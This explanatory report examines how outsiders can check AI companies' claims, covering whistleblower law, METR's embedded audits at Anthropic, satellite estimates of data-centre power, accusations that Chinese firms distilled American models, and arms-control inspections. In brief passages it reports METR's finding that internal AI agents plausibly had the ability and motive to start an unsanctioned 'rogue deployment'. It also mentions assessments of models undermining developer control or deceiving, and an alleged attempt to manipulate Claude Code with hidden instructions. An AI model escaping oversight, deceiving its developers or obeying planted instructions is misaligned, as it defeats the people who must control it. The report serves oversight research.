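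In the clearest case, Microsoft denied an insider's claim and then confirmed it. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review new models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He had heard this secondhand. Microsoft first said the tests had not used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that the tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

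In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said he had not known about this. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

### Which laws protect whistleblowers

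Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal, so employees who report a broken promise may not be protected. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously.

SB 53 narrows the gap in California, because a large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework. The act bars companies from retaliating against employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general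 whistleblower law if they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist.

US securities rules protect people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and bar companies from using secrecy agreements to prevent such reports. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had broken those rules. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports through an encrypted channel.

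### Checking an anonymous claim

An investigator first confirms privately that the source worked where they say they did, then asks how they know what they claim, including whether they attended a meeting or heard about it afterwards. Six employees who heard the same rumour are much weaker evidence than two who separately saw rejected requests for computing power.

Documents help, especially if they contain details an investigator can check elsewhere, such as dates, project names or the wording of a later announcement. Companies sometimes put hidden marks in internal documents to identify leakers, so publishing an original file can expose the source.

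The investigator then asks the company to respond to specific claims. Readers learn more from a flat denial that a particular test took place than from a statement that the company "takes safety seriously", and the denial can damage the company if it turns out to be false. Microsoft's denial was specific enough that the company had to correct it.

An auditor inside the company may be able to check an insider's claim against the original records. The insider would not have to copy anything, and the auditor could request those records as part of a wider set to avoid revealing who raised the issue.

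### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was the first assessment of this kind to cover several companies. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR examined the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI intentionally causing harm. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.

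METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public version, according to METR's announcement, quoted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

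The report assessed a risk across the industry and was not designed to check whether each company had kept its promises. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to doing that. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

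### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR then examined the same subject much more closely. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

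Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

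The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

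Anthropic had committed itself to an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from the public version of the risk report alone.

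### The redactions and Parliament's request

METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

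According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to run the unreleased models. Readers judging whether the true figure is nearer 1.3 or 3 can therefore rely on little except the public benchmark analysis and METR's reputation.

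On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

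Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of the public report, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

His argument seems strong. Anthropic says it worries that competitors will learn how to move faster, and a confidential copy would carry far less of that risk than publication, though it could leak. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little power to punish a foreign company that refuses. In 2018, Parliament obtained internal Facebook papers only because an American businessman who had them was visiting London.

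### How the publication terms compare

METR's terms at Anthropic have changed. For a separate review in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the text, though it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Those reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access that Anthropic announced that month. Under the new arrangement, METR's team of six uses Anthropic's internal tools, equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

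OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) sets out rules for agreeing the scope, settling disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

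| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Who decides whether to publish | METR, under the October terms | The assessors, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information |
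| What assessors can say about the limits | Whether the company removed anything, and whether it mattered to the conclusions | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's terms look better on access and redaction, but the November assessment shows that a ban on vetoes may achieve little by itself. METR began that assessment in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower redaction rights. The next assessment should show whether the new redaction categories would have protected the evidence that Anthropic removed. The "model architecture" category, for example, could cover much of what a competitor would want to know.

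NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the OpenAI pilot is also much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI may well have met that looser pledge, and the pilot could still be a step towards fulfilling Altman's.

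### Assurance levels for audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which help readers judge how much to trust an audit's conclusion. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular AI system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

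At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception. This is much harder than finding no sign of it, because they would need evidence that the company had not hidden a model, a computing cluster or a set of records. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make the top two levels feasible.

METR's work at Anthropic had several features of the second level, including interviews, internal data and a view of the whole company's research. But Anthropic could decline requests, so METR still had to trust the company on important points. After an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

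An audit can also go out of date within weeks as a company changes its models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want findings to expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a model lacked long-range autonomy could expire when the company gave the model better tools.

### Should outsiders rely on auditors whom companies invite?

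Invited auditors currently see far more than anyone else outside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also provide little evidence about the company's monitoring and internal rules, which its commitments often cover.

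These auditors have shown that they will criticise the companies they audit. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and later told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It therefore doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, but it still needs them to give it access.

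A company can refuse a voluntary audit. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, so the public may learn least from voluntary audits about the companies that most need checking. The public may not notice this gap. METR's staff have warned people not to assume that METR oversees all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if it found something seriously wrong.

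Cotra wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing as much concrete evidence as possible, because companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. Scientists could then draw their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Anthropic's redactions prevented this kind of check on METR's main estimate.

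A second group of experts could read the removed evidence in confidence and say publicly whether they agreed with METR. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work, but it could compare the auditor's conclusions with the evidence only if companies had to show it what they had removed.

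## Satellite images, power use and intelligence

An outsider with no access to an AI company's records can photograph its buildings from above. A large data centre takes months or years to build. It also uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs power and cooling equipment that is easy to see from above. Governments have long watched one another's weapons sites with their own satellites and sensors, called national technical means, which don't require the other state to grant access, and anyone can now buy similar images.

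### What a data centre looks like from above

The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of the right size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground or less, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels that cover less than 30 centimetres.

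Satellite images are especially useful for checking claims about construction. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In 2024, Khazna had promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but it later moved the first phase to December 2026.

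Images can also show whether a company has installed more equipment than its permit allows. According to the Federation, Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered flight showed 35. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints. An image from October shows 12, and by then xAI was allowed to keep 15 permanently.

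Counting turbines does not always show whether a company has broken the rules. At xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, the energy-data company Cleanview estimated that 59 turbines were visible in May 2026, while the state permit covered 41 permanent generators. But xAI had not yet installed any of the 41, and the 59 were mobile or semi-permanent units, so their legality depended on the rules for such units.

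Once a site is finished, ordinary images show much less about what happens there. They can't show how fast the fans are turning, and a full car park suggests only that staff are at work. Thermal images could help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to tell which buildings and cooling units are warm. The Federation lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research.

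### Estimating a site's power

Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, measures it and counts the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, gives the heat each unit can remove. Epoch then calculates the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. It estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

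Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. Epoch's further analysis suggests that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

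Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch therefore looks for several kinds of evidence about each site. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

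Colossus 2 offers a better test, because its owner later published its own figures. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, counted 119 chillers there in August 2025 and concluded that they could cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, using roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 chillers in September and also arrived at 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns the site, described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW in documents filed for its share offering.

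These estimates were also more accurate than Musk's own announcement. On 17 January 2026, he called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it was operational. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. SpaceX's filing supports the lower figure, since its first two clusters together come to about 430 MW, and Epoch thinks the second was not running until about April. By June, Epoch put the site at 946 MW.

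### From megawatts to FLOP

Rules about AI models often depend on how many operations (FLOP) went into training them, so an investigator would want to estimate that number from a site's power use. Epoch AI estimates that in September 2024 the first Colossus site had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 139 MW, or about 1.4 kW per chip. At that rate, a site with 100 MW for computing would run about 71,000 chips.

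An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is two and a half times the 10^26 threshold in the three US state reporting laws. But each step adds uncertainty:

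| Step | Value used | Possible error | Basis for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 MW | 1.4 times | Epoch's 80% range |
| Type of chip | H100 | 1.6 times | Newer chips at Colossus 2 do about 1.6 times as much per megawatt |
| Share of full speed | 40% | 1.3 times | Assumed |
| Time spent on one model | 100 days | 2 times | Assumed |

If all four errors pointed the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of nearly six. Independent errors partly cancel out, so it is more realistic to combine their logarithms:

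combined factor = exp √(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.6 + ln² 1.3 + ln² 2) ≈ 2.6

If each figure in the table is an 80% range, the training run probably used between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range may be too low. Epoch believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast.

The biggest source of error in this example is the estimate of how long the owner used the site to train one model, and better satellites would do little to improve it. A site of this size could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. An image can therefore show that the owner was able to train a model above the threshold, but the owner could have used the site during those weeks to answer customers' questions with existing models.

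### What images cannot show

No photograph of a data centre can show which model is running, who is using it or whether it breaks a rule. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models. The public learned of this from the contract, and the change of user may not have changed anything visible from above. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2 but cannot say how they divide its capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns the chips.

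Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation replies that images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, can show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install. The estimates for Colossus 2 also suggest that Heim and Pilz were a little too pessimistic about estimating the number of chips, at least for a large site whose owner's likely choice of chip is known. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, treats satellite images as a possible supplement to more robust methods.

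### Looking for undeclared sites

It is much easier to measure a known data centre than to find one that a government is hiding. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe five methods that a state could use without the suspected state's permission:

| Method | Possible sign of an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling equipment or unexplained heat |
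| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or local residents |
| Energy monitoring | Power use that known industry does not explain |
| Customs data | More chips entering a region than its declared sites need |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for specialised hardware |

Wasil and colleagues think that a site's total energy use could give a reasonable estimate of the computing done there, but that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They accept that a determined state could evade each of the five methods, so they propose combining methods with different weaknesses. A state that hid a building from satellites would still have to obtain the chips, pay for them and keep its staff quiet.

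Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking the activity of declared ones. Even perfect monitoring devices at every declared site would reveal nothing about an undeclared one. To find hidden sites, they rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They find whistleblower programmes relatively easy to set up but consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

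Sources disagree about how well satellites could find data centres by themselves. Epoch AI argues that the huge chillers at large sites are hard to hide. The Federation warns that analysts may be unable to pick out even a very large data centre unless they already know roughly where it is. Epoch's experience fits both views. It recognised Amazon buildings in Mississippi from above, but only after a newspaper had named the county. It has also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's.

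By December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Epoch concentrates on large sites in the United States, so a broader search might find more. Even so, public researchers are far from being able to subtract the chips at known sites from the chips sold and treat the remainder as suspicious. Many of the missing chips are probably in ordinary data centres below 100 MW.

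### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

A company can also copy much of a rival's model without building anything that a satellite could detect. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarise the allegations:

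| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, and 18 American models distilled in all |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting written reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions |
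| StepFun | Extracting reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the companies had used fraudulent accounts and spread their requests across several platforms. They acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate and common technique. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns and tacitly encouraged them, but did not direct them.

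These details make the allegations easier to test, because each American company can search its own records for the traffic, though outsiders can't. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, citing over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic identified the three companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, data about the requests and other technical indicators, and said industry partners had seen similar activity. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total. If the agencies relied on the American companies' records, their agreement with Anthropic adds less evidence than it appears to.

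China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said that distillation was normal and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That mainly defends the practice rather than addressing whether these six companies used fraudulent accounts. A foreign ministry spokesperson rejected "unfounded accusations" but said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

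A Moonshot employee had given a more specific answer in July, when a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. The employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The two-week gap is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's outputs, but a much weaker one against the broader accusation, because developers can add a late round of training in days and the agencies named 17 other models.

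Several of the experts Shen quotes complained that officials had not justified the claim. They also argued that copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs, so using them isn't theft. Even so, the AI-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) described the alleged actions as "intellectual property theft".

### What outsiders can test

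Chinese researchers have described some distillation in their own publications. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. An earlier Reuters review of over 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These documents are strong evidence that distillation happens in China, since the people who wrote them had little reason to invent it. They can't confirm the number of accounts or exchanges that the US agencies attribute to a particular company.

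Researchers can also test the models themselves. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, asked whether a suspect model had been distilled from a particular "teacher" model, meaning trained on its written reasoning. They trained one set of comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers, then measured how well each model predicted what the teacher would write. A suspect model that predicts the teacher about as well as the first set was probably distilled from it. In a small trial, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means it should wrongly flag about one in 50 models that were not distilled.

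The trial used models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones in the dispute. Investigators would need comparison models that closely resembled the suspect model, and these would be expensive to train at full scale. A positive result would also not establish how the company got the text. Users have posted a great deal of writing by Claude and GPT on the internet, so a developer could train on some of it without opening a fraudulent account.

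An American company could make its outputs easier to trace by watermarking them, or adding a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *Watermark Basins* (2026) studies whether the company could then detect the pattern in a suspect model just by sending it questions. Further training of the suspect model weakens the test, as does asking about subjects outside the copied material. The method also does not work for text that the company produced before it began watermarking.

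Statistical proof can be much stronger when someone builds directly on an openly available model. Language models tend to remember the last data they were trained on best, so a model's memory contains traces of the order in which it was trained on the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used this to test over 40 models that developers had adapted from known originals. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching the order so well. But a distilled model is trained on the teacher's outputs, not on the teacher's training data in its original order, so this result does not necessarily apply to the accusations against the Chinese companies.

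### A prosecution over diverted chips

US officials also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American export controls bar from China. Claims like this can be much easier to prove, because chips are physical goods, and buying and shipping them creates invoices, customs declarations and bank transfers.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments to China and said the shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their destination.

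A guilty plea supported by shipping and bank records is about the strongest possible evidence of a diversion. The defendants knew what they had shipped and faced prison for admitting it. However, the case doesn't show which models anyone trained on the chips, and it provides no evidence about Moonshot.

Satellites are a poor tool for catching smugglers. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, which would need only around 7 MW. That is far less than the sites Epoch concentrates on use, and the chips could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

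### The cost of revealing sources

Governments often know more than they can safely publish. In August 2019, President Trump posted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site. Amateur satellite trackers soon identified the American spy satellite that took it, and analysts could estimate how much detail its camera could capture. The photograph was convincing evidence of the damage, but other countries could also use it to learn what they needed to hide from.

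Publishing the evidence for the distillation claims would have a similar drawback. The accused companies would learn from a list of the fraudulent accounts which of their methods had failed and, by omission, which had worked. The list could also expose innocent customers whose requests had passed through the same intermediaries. But if a government publishes only its conclusions, other countries have to decide whether to trust it, and many remember the American intelligence errors over Iraq's weapons. Baker and colleagues list this difficulty for third parties among the main disadvantages of relying on intelligence.

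When secret information leads a government to a building, it can often buy and publish a commercial image of the site. Other people can then order their own image to check it, without learning how the government knew where to look. This wouldn't work for account records, which nobody else can collect. American companies could instead let examiners accepted by both sides choose a sample of the records and publish only their conclusion about it.

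### Who else can check

Small countries, journalists and residents can afford some of this work. The Federation says commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, although a recent, sharp image can cost several thousand. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, but they were good enough to confirm that work had begun at Ajman. Interpreting images takes training, and smaller countries could share analysts through an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that interprets satellite images of nuclear sites.

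Countries have much less equal access to other evidence. Local permits have been among Epoch's best sources in the United States, but many governments don't publish them. Customs and bank records belong to the states and companies that handle the trade. Most of the sharpest commercial images come from a few American and European firms whose governments can restrict what they sell. A country without its own intelligence service could photograph a suspicious building but have no way to find out what had been delivered there.

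Outsiders have a better chance of testing models, because several of the accused Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. Chen and Du, who work at an Indiana high school and Purdue University, developed their test without needing any government's permission. To apply it to the dispute, they would need a lot of the American models' written reasoning, which the American companies mostly keep hidden, partly to make distillation harder.

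## What arms-control inspections and investigations found

States that sign weapons treaties seldom trust one another, so they have spent decades developing ways to check what satellites cannot show. Most of this work is routine comparison of what a country declares about its weapons or nuclear material with what outsiders find. Checking is harder when one country accuses another of using or testing a banned weapon, because the accused country often controls the site.

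### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

The United States and Russia could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Each side therefore declared its warhead totals twice a year, with a separate figure for each missile base and submarine base. Each also notified the other whenever a missile entered or left service. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, so the Americans knew when to look.

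Each side could also send inspectors at short notice 18 times a year. Ten of these visits, called Type One inspections, were to bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were to sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts had to state how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

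Inspecting only ten missiles a year could still reveal a large violation. If a state had secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, inspectors choosing missiles at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year (1 − 0.9^10) and about a 96% chance within three years. If the state had cheated on only 1% of its missiles, the chance would be about 10% a year.

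The United States and Russia had carried out 328 New START inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications by early 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Both countries used their full inspection quotas in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Nine years of full quotas for both would total 324 inspections, so they seem to have kept using their full quotas until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020.

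The quota also let each side inspect the other without making an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a demand would have amounted to a public accusation.

### What the United States lost when inspections stopped

Russia formally suspended New START inspections in August 2022, blaming American travel restrictions (NTI's *New START Treaty*). It suspended the whole treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications.

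In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department said it had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Without inspections or Russian data, satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads.

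New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Putin's offer did not restore inspections, so each side would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November but agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December there were still no negotiations on a new treaty (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

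### How the IAEA accounts for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA reports carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

The work is a kind of bookkeeping. The operator of a plant gives the agency an itemised list of all its nuclear material, and inspectors check a sample of it by counting, weighing and measuring. They then calculate:

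material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A small discrepancy is normal, because no measurement is exact. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so at very large plants it can't rely on bookkeeping alone. Inspectors also leave seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

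The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a country reports with what inspectors find and with outside sources such as trade data and scientific papers, according to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Outside sources matter most for sites that a country hasn't declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA then created the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires countries to report more. With it, the agency can also conclude that a country has no undeclared material. For 2025, it reached that conclusion for 75 countries and was still working on 63 others that had the protocol in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

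The most serious current failure of inspection is in Iran. On 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 42 kg of uranium at this enrichment, as potentially enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten. The agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

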